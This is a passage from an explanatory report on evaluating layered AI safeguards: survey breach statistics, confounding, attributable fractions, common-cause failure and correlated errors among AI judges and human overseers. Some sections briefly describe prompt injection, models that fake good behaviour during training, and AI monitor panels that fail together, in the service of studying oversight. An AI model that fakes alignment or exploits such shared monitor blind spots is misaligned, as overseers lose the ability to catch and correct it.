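Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92 per cent lacked access controls. This figure is informative only when compared with the share of other organisations that lacked them. If that share was also 92 per cent, the controls made no visible difference. If it was 97 per cent, AI-related breaches were more common among organisations that had the controls.

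News reports can easily leave out this comparison. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, gives the 92 per cent but no figure for the rest of the sample. It is also easy to confuse the organisations that had an AI-related incident with the whole sample. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says that 68 per cent of organisations with an AI-related incident lacked AI governance policies, but ComplexDiscovery applies the 68 per cent to all 602 organisations.

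Without comparing organisations that have a safeguard with those that lack it, someone could blame almost any safeguard. In 2025, more than three quarters of organisations told IBM that they did no adversarial testing (attacking their own AI models to find weaknesses). Adversarial testing is part of release review, so someone could have written an equally alarming headline about that layer instead.

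The fall from 97 to 92 per cent is ambiguous too. More organisations may have installed access controls, so more of the victims had them, or the controls may have become less effective.

### Building the table

The 2026 study does allow a comparison, because IBM also reports that only 40 per cent of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. ComplexDiscovery gives the exact share with an AI-related breach as 21 per cent. These three percentages are enough for an approximate table.

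Of the 602 organisations, 126 (21 per cent) had an AI-related breach. If 92 per cent of those lacked access controls, 116 lacked them and 10 had them. Across the whole sample, 241 organisations (40 per cent) had controls, so 231 of them had no AI-related breach. The remaining 245 organisations had neither controls nor an AI-related breach.

| | AI-related breach | No AI-related breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
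| Lacked access controls | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| Had access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |

The risk in a group is the share of its members that had the breach. It is 32 per cent (116 ÷ 361) in the group without controls and 4.1 per cent (10 ÷ 241) in the group with them. The risk ratio is the first risk divided by the second, about 7.7.

The odds of an AI-related breach are the number of organisations that had one divided by the number that didn't. They are 116 ÷ 245 without controls and 10 ÷ 231 with them, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 11. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare. Here 32 per cent of the organisations without controls had a breach, so they were not eleven times as likely to have one as those with controls.

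Researchers use the odds ratio because it doesn't depend on how many unaffected organisations they recruit. If Ponemon had interviewed only half of the 476 organisations without an AI-related breach, and the same proportion of them had the safeguard, the odds ratio would have stayed at about 11, but the risk ratio would have dropped to 6.1.

The population attributable fraction is the share of incidents that would not have occurred if every organisation had the safeguard, assuming that the safeguard explains the whole difference in risk:

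attributable fraction = (overall risk − risk with the safeguard) ÷ overall risk

In this case it is (20.9 − 4.1) ÷ 20.9, or about 80 per cent. If the risk had been 4.1 per cent at all 602 organisations, 25 would have had an AI-related breach instead of 126.

This fraction is the most useful measure for someone deciding how to spend a repair budget, because it takes into account how many organisations lack the safeguard. If only 5 per cent lacked access controls, the same risk ratio of 7.7 would give an attributable fraction of 25 per cent. The fractions for different safeguards can add up to more than 100 per cent, so if one safeguard has a fraction of 80 per cent, the others may still account for more than 20 per cent.

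The table also gives an estimate of the controls' miss probability. They appear to miss only 13 per cent (4.1 ÷ 32) of the attacks that reach them, which would be impressive if the two groups were alike in every other way and the table were accurate.

### Two differently worded questions

The table is an illustration, because the 92 and the 40 per cent come from differently worded questions. The 92 per cent figure concerns organisations that lacked "proper" AI access controls, which ComplexDiscovery explains as role-based access (only the permissions a person's job requires) and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The 40 per cent figure concerns organisations that used any access controls on AI models and data.

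An organisation with a weak password system could therefore count as lacking proper controls under the first question but as using controls under the second. The table counts such an organisation as having no controls if it had an AI-related breach, and as having controls if it did not.

Suppose 30 of the 126 organisations with an AI-related breach used some access controls, but only 10 of those 30 had proper ones. If any controls count in both groups, the risk is 30 ÷ 241 with controls and 96 ÷ 361 without, and the risk ratio falls from 7.7 to 2.1. If 50 of the 126 used some controls, the risk is 21 per cent with or without controls, and the association disappears. The wording could explain the entire result, even if everyone answered honestly.

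IBM (2025), the press release for the previous edition, blurs the distinction between inadequate controls and no controls. Its headline describes 97 per cent as "lacking proper AI access controls", but its text describes the same 97 per cent as "not having AI access controls in place".

### Answers given after the breach

Ponemon's researchers interviewed people who already knew their organisation had suffered a breach. This hindsight makes missing controls look more dangerous than they are. Someone whose AI system has just leaked customer records is likely to conclude that its access controls weren't proper, while a manager elsewhere with identical controls and no leak has less reason to doubt them.

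Repairs after a breach have the opposite effect. An organisation that installs access controls in response to a breach, and then tells an interviewer that it uses them, looks like one whose controls failed. IBM reports that more than half of organisations plan to invest in AI security and governance tools after a breach, so some had probably started investing before their interview.

Comparing organisations with and without a safeguard can be misleading. In research on ordinary cybersecurity, Woods and Böhme report in *SoK* that simple statistics can make security spending, and even installing software updates, appear to increase the risk of a successful attack. The effect of security measures becomes visible once researchers account for how exposed each organisation is and what threats it faces.

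*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, found the same reversal in a compulsory government survey of Israeli firms. The 993 firms analysed had adopted an average of 15 of the 20 listed precautions. In a simple comparison, firms with more precautions were more likely to have had to handle a cyberattack in the past year, even after allowing for size and industry. Many of the firms with more precautions had probably adopted them after an attack or because they knew they were attractive targets.

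To get around this, the researchers needed something that led firms to take precautions but was not a response to a recent attack. They used whether a firm said it had fully implemented a government security directive from June 2017, well before the attacks the survey asked about. With this method, called instrumental variables, more precautions were associated with fewer attacks. For large firms that sold online and used cloud services, adopting all six of the most basic precautions reduced the estimated chance of having to handle an attack from 80 to 42 per cent.

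The researchers interpret implementing the directive as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and a vigilant firm may be safer in ways that a list of 20 precautions doesn't cover. Some of the fall from 80 to 42 per cent may therefore come from general vigilance. The survey also counted both attempted and successful attacks, so it measures something broader than harm.

Knowing when each organisation installed its controls would help the comparison. Gandal and colleagues cite two studies of American hospitals. Angst and colleagues (2017) found that hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. Kwon and Johnson (2014) separated investments made before a breach from those made after one, and found that hospitals that invested beforehand were less likely to have a breach later.

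### A sample of breached organisations

Every organisation in Ponemon's sample had suffered a data breach. The 476 without an AI-related breach had suffered another kind, caused by attackers, careless staff or failing computers, so they do not represent organisations in general. The risks of 32 and 4.1 per cent are shares of breached organisations, and an ordinary organisation's yearly risk of an AI-related breach could be far lower.

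Selecting only breached organisations can also create an association where none exists. Suppose that AI access controls are useless, and that 1 per cent of organisations have an AI-related breach each year whether or not they have them. Organisations with controls tend to be large and attract more ordinary attacks, so 4 per cent of them suffer another kind of breach, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 organisations of each type, a researcher who studies only the breached ones finds:

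| | AI-related breach | Other breach | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacked access controls | 100 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Had access controls | 100 | 400 | 0.25 |

The odds ratio is 2, so the useless controls appear to halve the odds of an AI-related breach. AI access controls can also look less effective than they are if the organisations that have them are better protected against ordinary breaches, because fewer of those organisations then enter the comparison group.

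Ponemon also didn't draw its sample at random. IBM warned in 2025 that margins of error can't be applied to the results, that nobody had tested whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did, and that the sample probably leaned towards organisations with mature security programmes. ComplexDiscovery reports the same limits for 2026.

Even with a random sample of this size, the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 21, because only 10 organisations had both access controls and an AI-related breach. In the 2025 study, 13 per cent of organisations reported an AI-related breach and another 8 per cent didn't know whether they had had one, which adds to the uncertainty.

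### Adjusting for heavy AI use

Confounding would remain even with a random sample and perfectly worded questions. A company that puts AI into every department within a year gives attackers many systems to try, and its security staff may not be able to set up access controls for all of them in time. Heavy AI use would then explain both the missing controls and the breach.

Researchers can adjust for such a factor by comparing only organisations that are similar in that respect. Nobody has published the figures needed to do this for the 602 organisations, but an invented example shows how much difference the adjustment could make. Suppose 287 of them use AI heavily and 315 use it lightly.

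| | Lacked controls | Of these, AI-related breach | Had controls | Of these, AI-related breach | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI use | 252 | 108 (43%) | 35 | 5 (14%) | 3.0 |
| Light AI use | 109 | 8 (7.3%) | 206 | 5 (2.4%) | 3.0 |
| All organisations | 361 | 116 (32%) | 241 | 10 (4.1%) | 7.7 |

The bottom row is the same as before, but within each group the risk ratio is only 3.0. The overall ratio is higher, at 7.7, because 70 per cent of the organisations without controls are heavy users, compared with 15 per cent of those with controls. On these figures access controls miss a third of attacks, rather than 13 per cent.

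The attributable fraction falls much less. After an adjustment, it equals the share of incidents in which the safeguard was missing multiplied by (1 − 1 ÷ risk ratio). With a risk ratio of 3, that gives 0.92 × (1 − 1/3), or 61 per cent, down from 80. Even a risk ratio of 1.5 would leave about 31 per cent, because so many of the affected organisations lacked the safeguard.

A single confounder could explain the whole ratio of 7.7 only if it were at least 7.7 times as common among organisations without controls and raised the risk at least 7.7 times. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues used this reasoning in 1959 against the suggestion that some hidden trait, rather than smoking, explained why smokers got lung cancer. In the table above, heavy AI use is about five times as common among organisations without controls and raises the risk about sixfold, but access controls still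 appear to help.

Differences in exposure can be nearly that large. In the Israeli survey, more than 80 per cent of large firms with high revenues, a high-risk industry and a significant internet presence had handled an attack, compared with 20 per cent of small firms with little presence online. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security measures, reports that the number of internet addresses and domains a web-hosting company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of indicators of the company's security explained only another 3 per cent.

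Weak security in general is another likely confounder. The same review discusses a finding that 69 per cent of organisations with multifactor authentication paid the ransom after a ransomware attack, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. A second login step doesn't help restore files that an attacker has locked. The review suggests that organisations with multifactor authentication have better security overall, including better ways to recover. AI access controls could similarly be a sign of a competent security team that would have prevented many breaches anyway.

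An adjustment can also raise the ratio. In the Israeli survey, the most attractive targets protected themselves more. If heavy AI users are likewise more careful than light users, adjusting for AI use would raise the ratio above 7.7. Including organisations that use no AI could also understate the effect. They have no AI system to protect and none that could be breached, so they may count as organisations without controls and without an AI-related breach. If 100 of the 245 used no AI, removing them would raise the risk ratio to 10.7.

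### When only sector averages exist

Regulators often don't have data from individual organisations. They may know only what share of each sector has a safeguard and how many incidents each sector reports. Drawing conclusions about individual organisations from such sector-level figures is called the ecological fallacy.

The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). In the 1930 American census, states with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of about −0.53. But individual foreign-born people were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than native-born people, with a correlation of about 0.12. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

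Something similar could happen with AI policies. Suppose a regulator compares 1,000 banks with 1,000 shops. Of the banks, 80 per cent have an AI policy and 12 per cent had an incident. Of the shops, 20 per cent have a policy and 3.6 per cent had an incident. The sector with more policies has more than three times as many incidents, so the policies appear useless or worse. But the figures for individual organisations might be:

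| | With a policy | Incidents | Without a policy | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Shops | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |

In both sectors, organisations with a policy have half the risk of those without one. Criminals prefer to attack places with money, so banks have more incidents, and this is also part of the reason they have more policies. This example is fairly realistic, since IBM found that attacks in which criminals used AI were most concentrated in financial services and energy.

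The regulator can't recover this table from the sector averages. The averages would be the same if all 120 incidents at banks had happened at those with a policy, making the risk 15 per cent for those banks and zero for the rest. They would also be the same if all 120 had happened at banks without a policy, making the risk 60 per cent for those banks and zero for the rest.

Comparing one year's average with the next has the same weakness. Between the 2025 and 2026 studies, the share of organisations with an AI governance policy fell from 37 to 32 per cent while AI-related breaches rose from 13 to 21 per cent. This doesn't establish that missing policies caused the rise. ComplexDiscovery reports that adversarial testing rose from 22 to 25 per cent over the same period, and the same reasoning would imply that testing caused breaches. Ponemon also recruits different organisations each year,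 so the averages don't show that any organisation dropped its policy.

### What the comparison supports

The 2026 figures are a good reason to examine access controls first. If the two questions measured roughly the same thing, access controls were much rarer among organisations with an AI-related breach than among the rest, and only strong confounding could explain the whole difference. An organisation without access controls on its AI systems doesn't need a precise risk ratio before installing some, since it would probably want such a basic protection anyway.

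The estimate that they would prevent 80 per cent of AI-related breaches looks too high, though, given how the attacks work. In the 2025 study, 17 per cent of organisations with an AI security incident reported prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI system reads. The attacker may not need to log in if an authorised employee asks the system to summarise a document containing those instructions, although tight permissions could still limit the damage. Another 24 per cent reported model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, possibly using only an ordinary customer account.

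IBM reports that the most common causes in 2026 were compromised applications, plug-ins and connections between programs, at 27 per cent, and badly configured cloud services, also at 27 per cent. Better access controls would prevent some of these breaches, but an attacker who comes in through a trusted plug-in may already have valid permissions.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concludes that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one. Multifactor authentication prevented 99 per cent of compromises in a study of individual Microsoft accounts. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared organisations, multifactor authentication was linked to the smallest reduction in insurance claims of the controls tested. The results may differ because organisations apply it inconsistently or face more determined attackers. An auditor who wants to know whether a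 company's runtime controls meet their specification therefore learns little from a survey that records only whether the company has them.

The comparison also can't rank access controls against the other layers. That would require similar tables for release review and human oversight, showing the share of organisations with each safeguard, both among those that had an AI-related breach and among the rest. Ponemon could improve the comparison with much the same interviews by asking both groups the same question about each safeguard, asking whether the safeguard was in place before the breach, and recording how much AI each organisation uses.

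Better survey data would not solve the problem that organisations tend to adopt safeguards together. A company with access controls is more likely to also test its models and train its staff, so few organisations differ in only one safeguard. Gandal and colleagues had data on 993 firms and 20 precautions, but they estimated only the effect of having more precautions and drew no conclusions about the effect of any particular one. The effects of individual safeguards are easier to separate when someone changes one safeguard at a time, in random order or in stages.

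## When safeguards fail together

Even a perfect study of each safeguard would give overlapping results, because several gaps can contribute to the same incident. For example, either a locked supplier list or a more careful clerk would have prevented the wholesaler's €8,000 loss, so the loss would appear in the results for both safeguards but only once in an incident total.

### Sufficient and component causes

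In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a way to describe diseases that have several causes. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. Removing any one component stops that set from producing the disease. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives the example of someone with poor balance from an old head injury who falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. A handrail might have prevented the fracture, even with the ice and the poor balance.

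AI incidents also happen only when a complete set of conditions is present. Suppose the payments company investigates 100 incidents and works out which repairs would have prevented each one. Sixty required gaps in both runtime controls and human oversight, so repairing either would have prevented them. Another 25 required only the gap in runtime controls, because the bank sent the money instantly and even a careful clerk would have been too late. The other 15 required only the gap in human oversight. These payments broke no rule that software could enforce, but a careful clerk would have noticed that nobody had ordered the goods.

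| Gaps the incident needed | Incidents | Prevented by repairing runtime controls | Prevented by repairing human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Runtime controls only | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Human oversight only | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 75 |

The attributable fractions, 85 and 75 per cent, add up to 160 per cent because 60 incidents count towards both. Rothman and Greenland note that such a sum has "no upper limit". Every incident also needed a faulty or dishonest invoice, so eliminating such invoices would prevent all 100 incidents and bring the sum to 260 per cent.

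They show the same overlap with invented cancer rates. Among people who smoke and drink, 12 in 100,000 develop head and neck cancer each year. The rate is 3 for drinkers who don't smoke and 4 for smokers who don't drink. If these differences are causal, smoking accounts for 75 per cent of the cases among people who do both, and alcohol for 67 per cent of the same cases.

Overlooking this can lead to bad arguments. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health estimated that up to 40 per cent of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol together left much less than 40 per cent to explain. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because it assumes that each case has a single cause.

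### Dividing the credit

A company may still want shares that add up to 100 per cent, for example to divide the cost of the incidents between two departments. One method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. It averages the added benefit of each repair across every order in which the company could make the repairs.

If the company repairs runtime controls first, it prevents 85 incidents, and repairing human oversight then prevents the remaining 15. In the opposite order, repairing human oversight prevents 75 and repairing runtime controls prevents the remaining 25. Averaging over the two orders gives (85 + 25) ÷ 2 = 55 incidents for runtime controls and (15 + 75) ÷ 2 = 45 for human oversight, the same result as splitting the 60 shared incidents equally.

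The method gives every order of repair the same weight, even if the company would never repair human oversight first. The shares also depend on which layers the analyst includes. Suppose a better release review would also have prevented the 60 shared incidents, but none of the others. Those 60 are then split among three layers, so the shares become 45 for runtime controls, 35 for human oversight and 20 for release review. The runtime controls' share falls by 10 points, although repairing them would still prevent 85 incidents.

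Rothman and Greenland doubt that any such division describes causation. Their example is a strain of chicken that develops yellow legs if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow legs in only one of them and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain, feeds some birds white corn, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Both conditions are necessary, but each farmer notices only the one that varies. Similarly, a company that uses the same software in every office but has clerks of varying skill would tend to blame human oversight for its incidents, while a company with equally skilled clerks and several software versions would tend to blame runtime controls.

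The Shapley split can be a reasonable way to share a bill, but it doesn't predict how many incidents a repair would prevent. No repair in the earlier example prevents 55 incidents. The split can also rank repairs wrongly. Suppose 45 of 100 incidents required only a gap in human oversight, while the other 55 required gaps in both release review and runtime controls. Human oversight gets the largest share, 45, against 27.5 for each of the others. But a company that can make only one repair should choose release review or runtime controls, since either would prevent 55 incidents.

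### Common-cause failure

Two layers may also fail together for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, the payment software and the clerks may both check bank details against the same supplier database. If someone enters the wrong account in that database, both will approve payments to it.

Suppose two layers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous events. If they fail independently, 1 per cent get past both. The usual way to allow for shared causes is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming developed for nuclear safety in the 1970s. It divides each layer's misses into a share β that comes from a common cause and affects every layer, and a remainder that is independent. If each layer has miss probability m, then:

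chance that both layers miss = βm + ((1 − β)m)²

With β = 0.2, a common cause defeats both layers in 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent of events. Each layer also misses 8 per cent independently, which adds 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64 per cent. The total is about 2.6 per cent, so assuming independence would understate the number of incidents by more than half.

| β | Two layers both miss | Three layers all miss |
|---|---|---|
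| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If the layers are independent, a third one reduces incidents by 90 per cent. With β = 0.2, it reduces them by only 22 per cent, and adding more layers can't bring the rate below 2 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) derive a similar limit in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* for AI auditors that share components with the system they audit. More of these auditors can't catch the faults that the shared components hide.

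A company can't infer β from the incident rate alone. Two independent layers that each miss about 16 per cent of dangerous events would also let 2.6 per cent through. A third independent layer of the same quality would prevent 84 per cent of the remaining incidents, so a company that wrongly assumed independence could greatly overestimate the benefit of adding one.

### How nuclear engineers estimate β

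*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of β as 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed backup equipment, and higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. A value of 0.2, or 20 per cent, would therefore indicate poorly separated equipment.

Estimates for American nuclear plants come from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Analysts read reports of failed pumps, valves and generators and look for common-cause events. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) lists four criteria for these events. At least two components in the same system must fail or deteriorate, the problems must occur close enough in time to threaten the system's ability to do its task, a single shared cause must link them, and that cause must not be the failure of other equipment.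 When it is unclear whether an event qualifies, analysts can count it as a fraction of an event.

They then compare common-cause events with single failures. Suppose plants with pairs of pumps record 100 failure events, 98 of which affect one pump and 2 of which affect both. In total 102 pumps fail, 4 of them in common-cause events, so β is 4 ÷ 102, or about 4 per cent. Ma and Kvarfordt report a similar share of events in real data, where about 2 per cent of failure events in groups of two affected both components between 1997 and 2015, down from 4 per cent between 1991 and 2005.

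Even this industry often has too little data. Only five American plants have more than one turbine-driven pump in the backup system that supplies water to their steam generators. In 15 years those pumps had no common-cause failures and at most one failure of an individual pump for each failure type, so the estimates are almost the same as the general averages that the analysts started with. Data are becoming scarcer as plants become more reliable. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that common-cause events across the industry fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020.

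AI incident files have a more basic gap because they contain only the events that got past every layer, whereas a nuclear plant records a broken pump even when the backup works. β calculated from such a file would be 100 per cent, however independent the layers were. To estimate β properly, a company needs to know whether each layer would have stopped each dangerous event, including those that another layer stopped.

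When a deficiency at a plant could have affected all the redundant components, the NRC adjusts the estimated probability of a common-cause failure, even if only one component has failed. An AI company could do something similar. If it finds that outdated supplier records misled the payment software, it should check what information the clerks were using before relying on the clerks as a backup.

### Shared weaknesses in AI safeguards

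Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques train a model on human ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on supervision from a weaker model. Five of the seven conditions could make all three fail. For example, they could all fail if AI abilities advanced very far or very suddenly, if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer was about as hard as producing it.

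Other combinations looked better, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge and adjusting a model's internal representations of concepts like honesty. Between them, these two techniques avoid almost all the weaknesses, but both could fail if a model generalised from its training in a dangerous way. The analysis is theoretical and lists what could make techniques fail together without estimating how often that would happen, so it can't provide a value for β.

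*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured joint failures directly. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a safeguard should block. A set of fixed rules and several AI models acting as judges each assessed the same actions.

| Pair of layers | Each layer alone misses | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
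| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In the beta-factor model, the result for the two judges corresponds to a β of about 0.46, far above the usual range for nuclear equipment. Both judges came from the same company, but a judge from another company failed together with them almost as often. The rules complemented the judges better, probably because they match text patterns rather than using a model.

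However, the rules missed 53 per cent of the dangerous actions in a set from areas they weren't designed to cover. Yang also warns that the data is too limited to prove that the rules and judges are independent, and points out that nobody was adapting attacks to get past them.

Other experiments find similar dependence among AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agree. Using better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)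 found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes.

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a component. In a classic experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to later theory, this can happen without shared code because some inputs are harder for everyone to handle correctly.

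It is unclear how much of the dependence among AI judges comes from difficult items. In Yang's data, the estimate ranges from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses. Kohli attributes only 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall to difficulty, but measures it by how much people disagree about an item. Some items may be hard for AI models but easy for people, which would make this estimate too low.

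The best repair depends on why the safeguards fail together. If two safeguards rely on the same faulty database, giving one of them a separate source should help. If some cases are hard for any AI model, a separate source may help little, and a human reviewer or a fixed rule is more promising. Even a human reviewer may not be fully independent, because a forged invoice good enough to get past the software may also get past a clerk.

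A group of safeguards can also look far more reliable than it is if they share a rare fault. In simulations for *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), three AI reviewers voted on unsafe tasks, and two votes were enough for approval. The reviewers approved at most 1.3 per cent of the tasks when they had no shared fault, but between 82 and 99.6 per cent when they had one, such as a faulty tool that all three used. A company that had never experienced the fault would see only the low figure. The voting procedure is itself a shared component, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out, so adding reviewers can't protect against a mistake in how the system combines their answers.

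### A strong layer can hide a weak one

A weak layer causes little visible harm when another layer stops nearly everything. Suppose 1,000 dangerous payments reach the runtime controls each year and the controls miss 0.2 per cent of them, so that two reach the clerks. Clerks who miss 20 per cent would let through 0.4 payments a year on average, and clerks who miss 80 per cent would let through 1.6. One incident in a year would be unsurprising in either case.

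Then a software update makes the controls miss 10 per cent. The clerks now face 100 dangerous payments a year, of which good clerks would let through 20 and bad ones 80. If the company has 80 incidents, it will probably blame the update, which caused almost all of them. But good clerks would have stopped 60 of the 80, and the weakness in human oversight may have existed for years.

Rothman and Greenland describe the same effect in medicine, where the strength of a cause depends on how common its companion causes are. Bad clerks do little harm when few dangerous payments reach them. The company could therefore measure the effect of better clerks accurately before the update and still badly underestimate how much they would help after it.

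Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its Claude models seem to have had a hidden weakness of this kind. The tests lacked explicit limits and live monitoring, which caused no visible harm until a configuration error left them connected to the internet.

Strong layers can also hide improvements in other layers. Yang added rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's misses from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. But the improved rules caught no additional action that any group of three AI judges had missed, so a count of the actions that got past the whole system would not have shown the improvement. The extra rules might still become useful if the judges got worse.

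### Relying on an earlier layer

Human oversight can also get worse because people trust the layer before it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer that alerted them to most of the events they were supposed to notice. When it failed to give an alert, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without the computer.

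Testing the person and the computer separately would therefore give a misleading result. Suppose a computer misses 10 per cent of events and a person working alone misses 3 per cent. If their misses were independent, 0.3 per cent of events would get past both. But if the person relies on the computer as much as those students did, and misses 41 per cent of the events it overlooks, 4.1 per cent would get past both, which is more than the person would miss alone.

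An automated system's good record can make the people supervising it less attentive. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers supervise an automated engine monitor while doing two other tasks. Volunteers detected about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability was constant, whether high or low, and about four fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. When supervising the monitor was their only task, volunteers detected nearly all the failures. Lack of time therefore seems to be part of the problem, and a clerk with 300 payments to read may miss failures for the same reason.

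Experience helps only partly. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

This effect can reduce the benefit of a repair. Suppose the payments company halves the share of dangerous payments that its runtime controls miss, from 10 to 5 per cent, but the clerks relax and begin to miss 70 per cent of those that reach them instead of 50. Incidents then fall by 30 per cent instead of the expected 50. If the company weakened the controls, the clerks would have more dangerous payments to deal with and might not keep up. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026)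 includes overloaded oversight among the ways that systems of several AI agents can fail.

An earlier layer can also rely too heavily on a later one. One of Yang's AI judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8 per cent if they didn't. The lower figure is justified only if someone is available to review the referrals and decides correctly.

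### Which interactions totals can reveal

A company can tell from an incident total that its layers fail together if it knows what to expect from independent layers. Suppose 1,000 dangerous payments reach two layers, and separate tests show that each misses 10 per cent of such payments. If the layers fail independently, the company should expect about 10 incidents, and chance alone would rarely produce 26. But the company can't tell from the total whether the extra incidents come from a shared database, from cases that are hard for both layers, or from clerks who trust the software.

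The timing of incidents can also point to a common cause. If 40 of a year's 50 incidents happen in the week after a change to the supplier database, a common cause is likely, though a wave of fraud can also produce a sudden cluster. A steady stream of incidents doesn't rule out a common cause, because two layers can share a blind spot that lets through a few payments every month.

The company can use totals to work out how many incidents needed both gaps if it tries the repairs separately under the same conditions. In the original example, repairing only runtime controls leaves 15 incidents, and repairing only human oversight leaves 25. If repairing both leaves none, the number that needed both gaps is 100 − 15 − 25 = 60. If the company instead makes both repairs everywhere at once, it can't work out this number from the totals, because incidents fall from 100 to zero whatever the overlap.

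Totals are least useful for finding a hidden weakness. As long as the runtime controls stop almost everything, the company will have very few incidents whether its clerks are good or bad. To find out how good the clerks are before the controls fail, the company would have to test them on the kinds of payment that the controls normally block.

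## Coding incidents one by one by the safeguard that failed

Few companies test their clerks like this, but most investigate at least their worst accidents. If investigators name the safeguard that failed in each one, an analyst can count the failures and rank the safeguards without knowing the volume of use or finding a comparison group. The ranking depends on the coding rule, the written rule the analyst uses to assign each incident to the safeguard that failed.

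### The counterfactual test

Investigators usually test a suspected cause by asking whether the accident would have happened without it. A locked supplier list would have stopped the wholesaler's €8,000 payment, so the unlocked list was a cause. Accident analysis in aviation uses the same idea. According to *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management*, correcting a condition at any level of the organisation should in theory break the sequence and prevent the accident.

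Several layers can pass this test in the same accident, as all three did for the €8,000 payment. The result also depends on how good a safeguard the investigator imagines. The wholesaler's standard allowed the clerk to miss 60 per cent of the fraudulent payments that arrived. A clerk who only just met that standard would probably have missed this one, but a clerk who telephoned every supplier with new bank details would have caught it. An investigator who compares each layer with a perfect one will conclude that nearly every layer failed in nearly every accident.

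### The four levels of HFACS

Aviation investigators often sort causes with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a list of failure types that Shappell and Wiegmann drew up to define the holes in the Swiss cheese model. The investigator works backwards from the accident through its four levels.

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and rule-breaking by the crew | A crew busy with a burned-out warning light doesn't notice that the plane is descending |
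| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The state of the crew and their surroundings | Tired pilots fail to coordinate with each other |
| Unsafe supervision | Decisions by the crew's managers | A manager pairs two inexperienced pilots for a night flight into bad weather |
| Organisational influences | Resources, culture and procedures | Budget cuts reduce training and flying time |

The levels now contain 19 categories, and some of the distinctions between them are subtle. For example, a pilot approaching a runway at night over dark water may feel that the plane is higher than it is. HFACS classes the pilot's mistaken response to this illusion as an error, but not the illusion itself.

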